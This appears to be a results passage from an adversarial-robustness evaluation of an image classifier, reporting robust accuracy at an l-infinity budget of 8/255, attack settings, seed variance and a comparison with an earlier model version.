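> Robust accuracy is computed over all 10,000 test pictures, including those the model misclassifies without an attack. Retention at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 56.4%. The 95% band for each curve is ±1.4 points and reflects only the sampling of test pictures. The attached plots show both curves down to zero. The attacks are Scionis and colleagues' 12,000-query sets, with their published steps and restarts, followed by Square Attack with 5,000 queries per picture. Going from 8,000 to 12,000 queries lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points at any budget. Square Attack then fooled the model on two more pictures at 8/255, which are counted as failures in the table.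 Across five training seeds, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for clean accuracy and 0.3 points at 8/255. The table describes the first seed. On the same pictures, the previous version of the model scores 49.9% at 8/255. The new model alone is right on 625 pictures and the old one alone on 475, a difference of 1.5 ± 0.65 points between these two networks. The attached files contain the weights, the code and the smallest successful perturbation for each picture in both norms.
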